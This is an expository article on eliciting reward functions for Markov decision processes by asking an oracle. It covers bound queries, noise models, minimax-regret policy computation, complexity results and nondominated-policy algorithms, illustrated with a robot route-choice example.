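# Eliciting reward functions by asking a reliable oracle: early methods and their assumptions

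## What it means to ask for a reward function

Reward elicitation is a way to find out what a robot or planning program should aim at by asking someone who knows. Such a program needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing it might do, with higher numbers for better ones. An engineer can write the rule by hand, or an algorithm can infer it from examples of a person doing the task well. In elicitation, the program instead asks questions such as "is this reward at least 5?" or "which of these two routes is better?" and uses the answers to work out as much of the reward function as the task requires. The oracle is whoever or whatever answers, usually a person, sometimes another program, and in many experiments a simulated user whose true preferences the experimenter has set in advance.

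### Why rewards are hard to write down

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), a distribution α over starting states, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A program can estimate the transition probabilities by recording which state follows each action, but it can't record rewards this way except in special settings with a simple, objective measure of performance. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction". Rewards also differ from person to person. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues had already made this point about decision problems in general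 in *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (1998), noting that utilities vary between users while probabilities stay the same.

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why people struggle to supply the numbers. The first is that people know what they prefer but not by how much. A warehouse manager may be sure that blocking a corridor is bad but have no idea whether its reward should be −3 or −30. *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of lecture slides by Boutilier (2014), describes buyers who award contracts by auction and care about more than price. They may not want one supplier to get too much of the business, but they can't say what a one per cent cut in that supplier's share is worth to them. So they add a constraint, rerun the software, look at the new cost and try again, often hundreds of times. The slides also describe an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two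 digits of their social security numbers and then bid for wine and chocolate. Those with digits above 50 bid 60 to 120% more than the rest. An arbitrary number can presumably influence a stated reward in the same way.

The next difficulty is the number of rewards to specify, since an MDP with n states and k actions has n·k of them. Regan and Boutilier test their method on a small computing centre with two servers, three levels of demand per server and three units of resource to share out. Even this problem has 90 states and 10 actions, and so 900 state-action pairs. The servers are the oracles, and each answer requires heavy optimisation and simulation, so long questionnaires are a burden even when no person has to answer them.

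Finally, people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. Suppose a robot stands in a doorway with reward 0, one step from a charging station worth 10, where the task ends. With γ = 0.9, the doorway has a long-term value of 0 + 0.9·10 = 9. Someone asked how good it is to be in the doorway may well answer 9. If the program treats that answer as the immediate reward, it will compute a value of 9 + 9 = 18, counting the charging station twice. Regan and Boutilier concede that their own questions, which concern single rewards, do not remove this confusion. They suggest asking people to compare whole policies or trajectories instead, though such questions are harder to answer or full of irrelevant detail.

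### Definitions and a running example

A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value from state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

V(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,π(s))·V(s′), summing over s′.

The same information has a second form, which most of the mathematics of elicitation uses. The occupancy frequency f(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

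f(s,a) = Σ γⁱ·Pr(state s and action a at step i), summing over i = 0, 1, 2, …

These frequencies add up to 1/(1−γ) over all state-action pairs, or 20 when γ = 0.95. The policy's expected value from the starting distribution is the sum of r(s,a)·f(s,a) over all pairs, written r·f. The frequencies depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, which the program already has, and the unknown rewards only multiply them. Any uncertainty about r therefore carries over linearly to the policy's value.

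Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one for the true reward. With g ranging over the frequencies that policies can produce,

regret(f,r) = max r·g − r·f.

Researchers in robotics more often work with trajectories. A trajectory ξ is one concrete course of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, assume that its reward is linear:

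R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, which are measured properties such as its duration, and w lists the weights, which determine how much each feature counts. The program knows the features and must learn the weights, so it learns one number per feature instead of one per state-action pair. This assumes that someone has picked the right features. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preference, so the program can learn only their proportions from comparisons.

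The running example is a robot that has to cross a building where people are working and can take one of three routes. Each route has two features, the time it takes and its intrusion, meaning how much it gets in people's way. The user's reward for a route is −(t·time + (1−t)·intrusion), where the weight t is between 0 and 1 and the robot does not know it.

| Route | Time | Intrusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
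| A | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6t |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6t |

For a user with t = 0.8, who cares mostly about speed, routes A, B and C have costs of 3.2, 4 and 6.8. Route A is best, so B has a regret of 0.8 and C has a regret of 3.6.

### From utility elicitation to rewards

The idea of asking comes from decision analysis, where analysts have long had to find out a client's utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function scores state-action pairs. Their classic method is the standard gamble. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of any other outcome x, the analyst asks for the probability p at which the client would be indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The lottery has expected utility p·1 + (1−p)·0 = p, so p is the utility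 of x. In an example from Boutilier's slides, a client who is indifferent between car 3 and a lottery with an 85% chance of the best car assigns car 3 a utility of 0.85.

That still requires the client to give a precise number. A bound query is a yes-or-no question in which the analyst fixes p and asks whether the client prefers x to the lottery. A yes means that the utility of x is at least p. This yields less information than a precise number but is much easier to answer. When Regan and Boutilier ask "is r(s,a) at least b?", they rely on being able to recast the question as such a gamble.

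Work on utility elicitation also showed that a good decision seldom requires the whole utility function. According to Boutilier's slides, the 1998 study of prenatal testing by Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues had 22 possible outcomes and 18 strategies, but only four strategies were optimal for any of the utility functions that clinical analysts had collected. A few questions that identify which of the four suits a patient can therefore replace a full assessment. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used this idea in a stopping rule, asking questions until the expected loss from the current recommendation fell below a set threshold. They chose each question by its expected value of information, looking one question ahead. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, objected that looking only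 one question ahead can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with later ones, and treated the whole interview as a sequential decision problem. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, chose questions to reduce minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any choice can guarantee. Regan and Boutilier then applied that criterion to MDPs.

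### Asking compared with watching

The main alternative to asking is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes demonstrations, assumes they are optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that explains them. This works only if somebody can demonstrate the task. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) describe two tasks that are hard to demonstrate, moving a robot arm with many joints and driving aggressively. They ask people to compare two trajectories instead. Bıyık and Sadigh add that what people demonstrate tends to differ from what they prefer.

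A good demonstration carries more information than an answer. If an optimal driver takes route B, the robot learns that B is at least as good as A and at least as good as C, while one comparison query settles only one of those. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls learning from comparisons very inefficient because it builds a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers. But a program that asks questions can choose them, which makes up for this. A demonstrator shows whatever the situation calls for, and may show the same thing repeatedly, whereas the program can ask directly about whatever is uncertain. Regan and Boutilier allow questions about any state-action pair, including ones the robot has never visited, so their program never has to choose between earning reward and exploring.

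A designer can use both observed behaviour and answers to questions. In Regan and Boutilier's framework, each can add constraints on the feasible reward set (all reward functions consistent with what the program knows so far).

### The query loop

Nearly all elicitation methods follow the same loop. The program maintains a representation of the remaining uncertainty about the reward function, chooses a query, updates the representation with the answer, and then stops or repeats.

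Suppose the user choosing among the three routes has a true weight of t = 0.8. The robot initially knows only that t lies between 0 and 1. It asks whether the user prefers A or C. The user prefers A, so 8 − 6t is less than 2 + 6t, which means t is above 1/2. The robot then asks about A and B. The user again prefers A, so 8 − 6t is less than 4, which means t is above 2/3. Route A now beats both of the others for every remaining value of t, so the robot can stop asking even though it can't tell whether t is 0.7 or 0.95.

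*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier work into two main classes by how it represents the unknown weights. In the robust approach, the program keeps a set of possible weights and removes any that contradict an answer, as the robot did above. In the Bayesian approach, it keeps a probability distribution over weights and updates it with Bayes' rule, which requires an answer model, the assumed probability of each answer given the true reward. Suppose the robot starts with a uniform distribution over t and expects the user to be right nine times in ten. After the user prefers A to C, it puts a probability of 0.9 on t being above 1/2, without ruling out any value of t.

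Stopping rules vary just as much. Escamocher and colleagues mention stopping when one option is proved optimal, when the loss falls below some threshold, when a limit on time or effort is reached, or when the user gets tired. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) uses a fixed number of queries. Its robot works in an industrial building where the user has marked one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The robot starts with a path that obeys all of these rules, and each query asks the user to compare the current path with a new one that may break a rule to save time. The preferred path becomes the current one, and the robot can follow it while the queries continue.

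### Three meanings of "reliable"

When researchers call an oracle reliable, they may mean that it is always right, as Regan and Boutilier assume. If the oracle says that a reward is at least 5, they permanently remove every reward function that puts it lower from the feasible set. They can also translate "I'm not sure" into a constraint that the reward lies within a small distance ε of the number in the question. They leave wrong answers to future work.

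An oracle may instead be right most of the time and go wrong chiefly when the options are close. Bıyık and Sadigh use the common softmax model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory ξ₁ to ξ₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)))).

With t = 0.8, route A beats C by 3.6, and a user who fits this model picks A about 97% of the time. With t = 0.51, the gap is only 0.12 and the user picks A about 53% of the time. Many versions of the model multiply the gap by a "rationality coefficient". Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues describe it as capturing how much noise to expect in a person's behaviour, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. When the coefficient is zero, the answers are random, and as it grows, the error rate approaches zero.

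The oracle may instead err at a fixed rate, however different the options are. Escamocher and colleagues assume that each answer is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others, and give 0.1 as an example. At that rate, twenty queries produce two wrong answers on average, and the chance that all twenty are correct is only 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

The choice between the last two models matters because they predict different mistakes. Under the softmax model, most mistakes are between options of nearly equal merit, so they do little harm. A user with a fixed error rate is as likely to confuse A and C when the difference is 3.6 as when it is 0.12. This seems less like human hesitation, but Wilde and colleagues give two reasons to allow it. First, the softmax probabilities depend on the units of the features. Recording time and intrusion in units a tenth the size makes every number ten times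 larger and raises the 53% above to 77%, although the user has not changed. Second, people sometimes answer with something in mind that the features leave out. A warehouse operator may want different routes on different weekdays, and their answers will look erratic when judged by the features alone, even where the recorded difference between two routes is large. Wilde and colleagues' own answer model requires only that the user is right more than half the time on every pair. This accuracy may vary with the pair or stay constant, and setting it to 1 gives the oracle that is always right.

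All of these models assume that a true ordering exists and that departures from it are random. Boutilier's slides include a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that casts doubt on this assumption. Faced with a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same two programmes were described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, 78% preferred the gamble.

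## Choosing a policy when the reward is only partly known

Regan and Boutilier set aside the doubts about people's answers raised by the experiment with the 600 lives. Their program's feasible reward set, R, is therefore certain to contain the true reward, but the program must choose a policy before the true reward has been identified. It chooses one after every answer, because whether it should ask another question depends on how much its best current policy could still lose.

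They assume that R is a bounded polytope, a flat-sided region defined by linear inequalities. The answer "yes, r(s,a) is at least 5" gives one such inequality, and an expert's initial bounds take the same form. If the program uses only bound queries, R is a box, in which each reward varies independently between its own lower and upper limits.

### Regret in the worst case

The regret of a policy with occupancy frequencies f depends on the true reward r, which the program doesn't know. Regan and Boutilier therefore look at the least favourable reward in R. This gives the policy's maximum regret:

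MR(f) = max regret(f,r), over all r in R.

The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

MMR = min MR(f), over all policies f.

They describe this as a game in which the program picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks a reward in R, along with the best policy for that reward, to make the program's loss as large as possible. If the program's policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ in expected value, whatever the true reward is.

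Before the robot in the running example asks anything, the user's t could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each route's regret is largest at one end of that range, so checking the two ends is enough.

| Route | Regret at t = 0 | Regret at t = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 |

At t = 0, for instance, route A costs 8 and route C costs 2, so A has a regret of 6. The robot chooses B because its regret is never more than 2, even though B is the best route only when t is between 1/3 and 2/3.

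Most earlier work on MDPs with uncertain parameters used the maximin criterion instead, which selects the policy with the highest value under the worst reward. In the example, the highest possible costs of A, B and C are 8, 4 and 8, so maximin also selects B. But suppose the robot beeps constantly, adding 10 to every route's intrusion. For any given user, all three routes get worse by the same amount, so the best route and the maximum regrets of 6, 2 and 6 don't change. The highest possible costs, however, are now 18, 14 and 12, all at t = 0. Maximin therefore switches to C, which is 6 worse than the best route for a user who cares only about speed. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case value does not distinguish a policy that performs poorly from a situation that is hard for every policy.

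Sometimes the best policy under minimax regret is to choose between actions at random. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009), gives an example with two actions, the first with a reward between 0 and 3 and the second with a reward between 1 and 2. Maximin selects the second because it yields at least 1, but its regret is 2 if the rewards turn out to be 3 and 1. The first also has a regret of 2 if the rewards turn out to be 0 and 2. Choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is lower than the maximum regret of either action alone. However, Grand-Clément (2026) remarks in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomised policies can be difficult to explain in applications such as health care.

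The program only needs to consider policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Xu proves that one of these policies always achieves the minimax regret. Any policy that also depends on earlier events has the same occupancy frequencies as one that doesn't, and policies with the same frequencies have the same regret under every reward.

One weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores how probable each reward is, so a very unusual user counts as much as a typical one. Another is that adding an option can change the chosen policy even if the program never uses that option. Suppose that a fourth route takes 20 units of time and has no intrusion, so that it costs 20t. At t = 0 this route is free, which raises the regret of B from 2 to 4 and that of C from 0 to 2. The robot previously did best to take B alone. It now does best to take B with probability 2/3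 and C with probability 1/3, for a maximum regret of 10/3, and it never takes the fourth route. Regan and Boutilier note that Leonard Savage, who originally suggested the criterion, did not endorse it.

### The computation of 2009

Programs usually solve an MDP stage by stage, working backwards from later rewards to earlier ones, and they can often do the same for maximin when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Regan and Boutilier argue that this does not seem to work for minimax regret. Solving by stages would let the adversary choose a new reward at each stage, so blocking the same corridor could carry a penalty of 3 the first time and 30 the next. No single reward function in R assigns both penalties, so the calculated regret would be too high.

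They instead write the whole problem as one linear program, which searches for the frequencies f and the smallest number δ such that

r·g − r·f ≤ δ, for every policy g and every reward r in R,

Σₐ f(s′,a) = α(s′) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·f(s,a), for every state s′,

where the sum on the right runs over all s and a, and no frequency is negative. The equation makes the visits to each state add up, so that f belongs to a policy that the program could actually follow. The inequality says that no rival policy g beats f by more than δ.

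That inequality stands for infinitely many constraints, one for every combination of g and r, but most are redundant. For a fixed f, the regret is the maximum of many linear functions of r, so it is convex, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The program therefore needs only one constraint per corner, with g set to the optimal policy for the rewards at that corner. But a box with 50 unknown rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, too many to list.

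Regan and Boutilier therefore generate constraints only as they need them, a technique that goes back to Benders' decomposition of 1962:

1. The master problem is the linear program above with only a few of the constraints. Its solution is a policy f and a value δ.
2. The subproblem searches the whole of R for the reward and rival policy that give f its maximum regret.
3. If that regret equals δ, then f is the minimax-regret policy and the program stops. Otherwise it adds the new reward and rival to the master problem and solves it again.

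Suppose the robot starts with one constraint, with t = 1 and route A as the rival. The master problem selects A with δ = 0. The subproblem then finds that at t = 0 route C beats A by 6. With this second constraint, the master problem must keep the regret low at both ends of the range, so it selects B with δ = 2. The subproblem finds no regret above 2, so the robot settles on B after two rounds.

The master problem leaves out constraints, so its δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, while the maximum regret of f is an upper bound. Both bounds hold even if the program stops early. Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between them shrank very quickly at first on 20 randomly generated MDPs with ten states and five actions.

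Nearly all the computing time goes on the subproblem. Written with occupancy frequencies, it contains the product r·g of two unknowns, which makes it a non-convex quadratic program. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by working with values. Let V(s) be the value of state s for the rival policy, and let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in s and following the rival policy from then on. The subproblem maximises the rival's expected value minus r·f, subject to

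Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′),

V(s) ≥ Q(s,a),

V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M·(1 − I(s,a)).

Here I(s,a) is 1 for the action that the rival policy takes in state s and 0 for every other action, and M is a large constant. For the chosen action, the term with M vanishes and the two inequalities force V(s) to equal Q(s,a). For the other actions, M is large enough that the last inequality has no effect. Everything is now linear except that each I(s,a) must be 0 or 1, which makes this a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per state-action pair. Its computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier considered the exact method feasible only for small MDPs.

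For larger problems, the method lets I(s,a) take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. V(s) may then include a fraction of M and be far too high. The resulting reward still belongs to R, so the method keeps it, discards V and solves an ordinary MDP for that reward. This gives a regret that f could have under a reward in R, though perhaps not the largest. On random MDPs, the resulting estimate of minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average. For the computing centre with two servers, each calculation took less than three seconds.

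This method can underestimate the minimax regret but never overestimate it, so a stopping rule based on it may end the questioning too early. If the method gives a minimax regret of 2, the true figure is at least 2, so the user could lose more than 2.

### Why the problem is hard

The same year, Xu and his adviser, Shie Mannor, published part of Xu's thesis as a conference paper. They showed that finding a policy that minimizes maximum regret is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. A polynomial-time algorithm that solved every instance would therefore also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Even calculating the maximum regret of a given policy is NP-hard.

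Xu's proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, which is to decide, given a matrix H and a list of limits b, whether there are numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each 0 or 1, such that Hx ≤ b. He turns this into an MDP in which one option always gives a reward of −1. The alternative leads to n further states, each with two actions whose rewards are −xᵢ and −(1−xᵢ). The xᵢ are unknown and may be any numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy Hx ≤ b. The better action in each state loses the smaller of xᵢ and 1−xᵢ, which is zero only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. So the option with reward −1 has a maximum regret of 1 if the original problem has a solution, and less than 1 if it has none. A fast way to calculate maximum regret would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

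The rewards in this proof depend on each other, through H and through each pair of actions. Bound queries produce a box, in which each reward can vary independently, but this may not make minimising regret much easier. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) cites a proof that minimising regret is strongly NP-hard even over a box when the uncertain numbers are coefficients of the objective, as rewards are. However, that proof is about optimisation problems in general, and MDPs are a special case that could in principle be easier.

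NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, and Xu describes two kinds of instances that are manageable. If R has few corners, a program can solve the MDP at each one, then find the minimax-regret policy with one linear program that has a regret constraint for each corner. A linear program also works if only a few policies are optimal for at least one reward in R. A box has far too many corners for the first approach, and Regan and Boutilier pursued the second.

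### Nondominated policies

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in R. In the running example, A, B and C are nondominated because each is best for some t. A route with a time of 7 and an intrusion of 3 would be dominated. Although it is faster than C and less intrusive than B, its cost of 3 + 4t is higher than C's whenever t is below 1/2 and higher than B's whenever t is above 1/4, so it is not optimal for any user.

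Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, observe that the adversary needs only nondominated policies. For any reward it picks from R, the program's loss is largest against the optimal policy for that reward, which is nondominated by definition. If the program has a list Γ of all nondominated policies, it can replace the mixed-integer subproblem with one small linear program for each policy g in Γ, which finds the reward in R that gives g its greatest advantage over f. The policy with the greatest advantage supplies the next constraint.

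They tested this on very small random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions. It took roughly a tenth as long as their 2009 method. The single linear program of Xu and Mannor took more than 100 seconds once an MDP had over 1,000 nondominated policies. These times exclude the time needed to find Γ.

To find it, Regan and Boutilier adapted an algorithm for partially observable MDPs, where the program can't directly observe which state it is in. Their version, πWitness, starts its list with the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward in R. It then makes one local change to a policy on the list, replacing the first action taken from one starting state and then following the policy as before. A linear program searches R for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. Such a reward is called a witness, because it shows that the list is missing a policy. The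 algorithm adds the optimal policy for the witness to the list and searches again. It finishes when no local change to any policy on the list has a witness.

The list is then complete. If a nondominated policy were still missing, there would be a reward for which no policy on the list is optimal. By a standard theorem about MDPs, some local change would improve the list's best policy for that reward. The changed policy would outperform every policy on the list at that reward, so the algorithm would have found a witness.

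The running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions and constraints on R, and in the number of nondominated policies. Minimax regret is therefore easy to compute when there are few nondominated policies, despite Xu and Mannor's result, but there can be a huge number of them. Regan and Boutilier found that this number depends mainly on how many unknown numbers the reward function contains, which they call its dimension. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no properties of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the mean number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11, and the mean run time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. They then kept the number of states at 64 and increased the dimension, using 20 random MDPs for each row below.

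| Reward dimension | Mean number of nondominated policies | Mean run time of πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of policies varied widely around these averages. At dimension 8, the standard deviation was 5,514, almost as large as the mean. A dimension of 8 is also small. For example, an MDP with 64 states and five actions would have 320 unknown rewards if nothing linked them. The approach relies on the designer knowing that the reward is a sum of a few simple parts.

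### Working with an incomplete list

A program may have to make do with some of the nondominated policies. Let V(r) be the best value that any policy achieves when the reward is r, and let V′(r) be the best value that a policy on the incomplete list Γ′ achieves. The error of the list is the largest difference between the two:

ε = max (V(r) − V′(r)), over all r in R.

Regan and Boutilier prove that a program using Γ′ underestimates the minimax regret by at most ε and selects a policy whose true maximum regret is at most 2ε above the minimum.

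In the running example, suppose that the adversary's list contains A and B but not C. The error is largest at t = 0, where B costs 4 and C would cost 2, so ε = 2. The robot chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and calculates a maximum regret of 4/3. But at t = 0 this lottery costs 16/3 on average, so its regret compared with C is 10/3. That exceeds the true minimax regret of 2 by 4/3, which is within the bound of 2ε = 4.

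The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The policy's true maximum regret is at most ε above the calculated value, because no missing rival is more than ε better than the best one on the list. The calculated value is never above the true minimax regret, because it is based on fewer rivals. The policy's maximum regret is therefore at most ε above the true minimax regret.

A short list can be very accurate if it contains the right policies. Regan and Boutilier made πWitness process first the policies that had improved V′ the most when they were added. On MDPs with 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, the calculated minimax regret was within 2% of the true figure after 500 policies. Finding those policies took less than two hours and can be done before the first question. Each calculation of minimax regret then took under 0.4 seconds. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough, and each calculation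 took 0.2 seconds. However, they could measure the error only because they had also computed the exact answer. πWitness gives no bound on ε while it is running, so somebody who stops it early doesn't know how accurate the list is.

### The region-vertex algorithm

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) supplied the missing bound by introducing the nondominated region vertex algorithm. Each policy on an incomplete list has a region of R in which it is the best policy on the list. V′ is linear within that region and V is convex, so V − V′ is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. The algorithm can therefore find the list's exact error by solving an ordinary MDP at each corner. It adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error, recomputes the regions, and repeats until the largest error is at most a preset threshold,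 which is then a guaranteed bound on ε.

In the running example, the algorithm might begin at t = 0 with route C. At t = 1, the other corner of R, C costs 8 and the best route, A, costs 2. The error is 6, so the algorithm adds A. The regions of A and C meet at t = 1/2, where both cost 5 and B costs 4, so the largest error is now 1. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm stops. The robot can still select B, because the list restricts only the adversary, and B's maximum regret compared with A and C is 2, the correct value. With a lower threshold, the algorithm adds B and finds no error at the new corners, t = 1/3 and t = 2/3.

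Regan and Boutilier compared it with πWitness on random MDPs with 128 states. It was faster on small problems, but its advantage narrowed when the reward dimension rose from 6 to 8, presumably because regions in more dimensions tend to have far more corners. The error fell below 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000.

They also let the list change during elicitation. Each answer shrinks R, and some policies on the list are no longer optimal for any reward that remains. In the running example, once the user has preferred A to C, t must be above 1/2 and C can be removed. The program can test each policy with a small linear program. Often it can use a quicker check and keep the policy if the corner at which the algorithm first found it still belongs to R. Removing policies makes each calculation of minimax regret faster, which leaves time to add new policies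 relevant to what remains of R. The program stops asking when the calculated minimax regret plus ε is below an acceptable level. Unlike the stopping rule based on the linear relaxation, this rule limits the user's loss.

Their test case was a model of a system that helps people with dementia with everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The system can prompt the person more or less intrusively or call a caregiver, and its reward function has 12 unknown numbers. To keep each calculation of minimax regret under one second, they used a list with less than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed list, further questions could not reduce the bound on regret below about 18% of its starting value. The bound fell to zero when the program spent ten seconds after each question removing and adding policies.

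### Recent work on minimax regret

Later researchers have mostly turned to MDPs whose transition probabilities are also uncertain. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues made this extension in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) because existing minimax regret algorithms handled only uncertain rewards. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes developed a stage-by-stage method in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) and later added a corrigendum about an error in the paper.

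The methods of 2009 to 2011 depend heavily on a policy's value being linear in the reward, as the results of Engelen and colleagues show. In one of their examples, an uncertain transition probability x ranges from 0 to 1, and one policy may pass through the uncertain transition repeatedly. Its advantage over another policy is x(1−x)/(4−x), which is zero at both ends of the range and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. An algorithm that checked only the ends would find no difference between the policies. Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking a bound on the regret of one given policy can be harder than the problems in NP are thought to be, although they assume that the rewards are known.

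Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a finite list of possible MDPs that can differ in both rewards and transition probabilities. They assume that the true MDP becomes known shortly before the program has to act, and ask how well it can do with a few policies prepared in advance. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one policy, if that policy can't be a lottery. This is consistent with Xu's result that a finite list of reward functions is manageable, because his linear program allows lotteries and keeps the transition probabilities fixed. Their exact algorithm found single policies as good as those from existing methods, and proved far more often that its solution was optimal. On all their test problems, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero.

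For reward elicitation, this suggests asking only enough questions to choose between a few prepared policies. If the robot prepares routes A and C and asks which the user prefers, the user's regret is at most 1, compared with 2 for taking B without asking. The algorithm of Lutz and colleagues would be hard to apply to a whole polytope of rewards, because someone would first have to reduce the polytope to a finite list. Listing its corners is not enough when there is more than one policy. In this example, either A or C is the best route at each corner (t = 0 and t = 1), so checking only the corners would miss the pair's largest regret, which occurs at t = 1/2.

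## Questions that are taken to have exact answers

The most direct question a program can ask is how large the reward is for a given action in a given state. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) studies programs that can use money, time or computing effort to reduce uncertainty in an MDP's parameters. According to Regan and Boutilier, the paper's method for rewards uses random samples to estimate how much a noisy reading of one reward would help.

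Delage and Mannor choose policies by a percentile, picking the policy that does best at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose the robot in the running example treats t as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At 90% confidence, it takes route B, which always costs 4, because A and C each have a 90% chance of costing no more than 7.4. At 25% confidence, it takes A or C, since each has a 25% chance of costing no more than 3.5. A designer can thus make the program more cautious or more optimistic by changing the confidence level. But Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile gives no bound on how much the program could lose.

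They also object to asking people for exact rewards, and ask yes-or-no questions instead. An exact number would determine the reward at once, whereas a yes or a no is only guaranteed to halve the range of possible values. It takes seven answers to shrink the range to less than 1% of its original length.

### Bound queries and gambles

In the bound query "is r(s,a) at least b?", the program picks b between its current lower and upper limits for that reward. A yes raises the lower limit to b, and a no lowers the upper limit to b. If the feasible reward set is a box, the answer slices off part of it at right angles to one axis and leaves the limits on all other rewards unchanged. Regan and Boutilier always set b to the midpoint of the limits, so either answer removes half of the box.

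The question contains a number, but the program doesn't have to show it to the user. It can present the same question as a standard gamble. Suppose the reward for blocking a corridor lies somewhere between −30 and 0. The program needs one event at each end of this scale, such as an uneventful trip with a reward of 0 and a collision with a reward of −30. To ask whether blocking the corridor is worth at least b, it offers a gamble in which the better event has probability

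p = (b − worst) / (best − worst).

For b = −12, p is 18/30 = 0.6. The user then only has to say which is better, a robot that is certain to block the corridor or one that has a 60% chance of an uneventful trip and a 40% chance of a collision. The gamble is worth 0.6·0 + 0.4·(−30) = −12, so if the user prefers the blocked corridor, its reward is at least −12.

### Choosing which reward to ask about

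The program still has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of rewards to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compare two simple rules, both of which start from the gap between the largest and smallest values that a reward can still have:

Δ(s,a) = max r(s,a) − min r(s,a), over all r in R.

The first rule, halve largest gap, selects the state-action pair with the largest Δ(s,a) for the next question. Choosing this way takes little computation because it doesn't require calculating minimax regret. The program needs minimax regret only to decide when to stop, and could calculate it after every few answers instead of after each one.

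The second rule, called current solution, also considers how much each reward matters to the decision. Let f be the occupancy frequencies of the policy with the minimax regret, and let g be those of the rival policy that the adversary chooses against it. The rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

max { f(s,a)·Δ(s,a), g(s,a)·Δ(s,a) }.

If neither policy ever takes action a in state s, the reward for doing so can't affect the difference between them, so the score is zero. In the following made-up case, a robot has three uncertain rewards.

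| Place | Limits on the reward | Gap | Visits under f | Visits under g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | −30 to 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | −10 to 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Loading bay | 4 to 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

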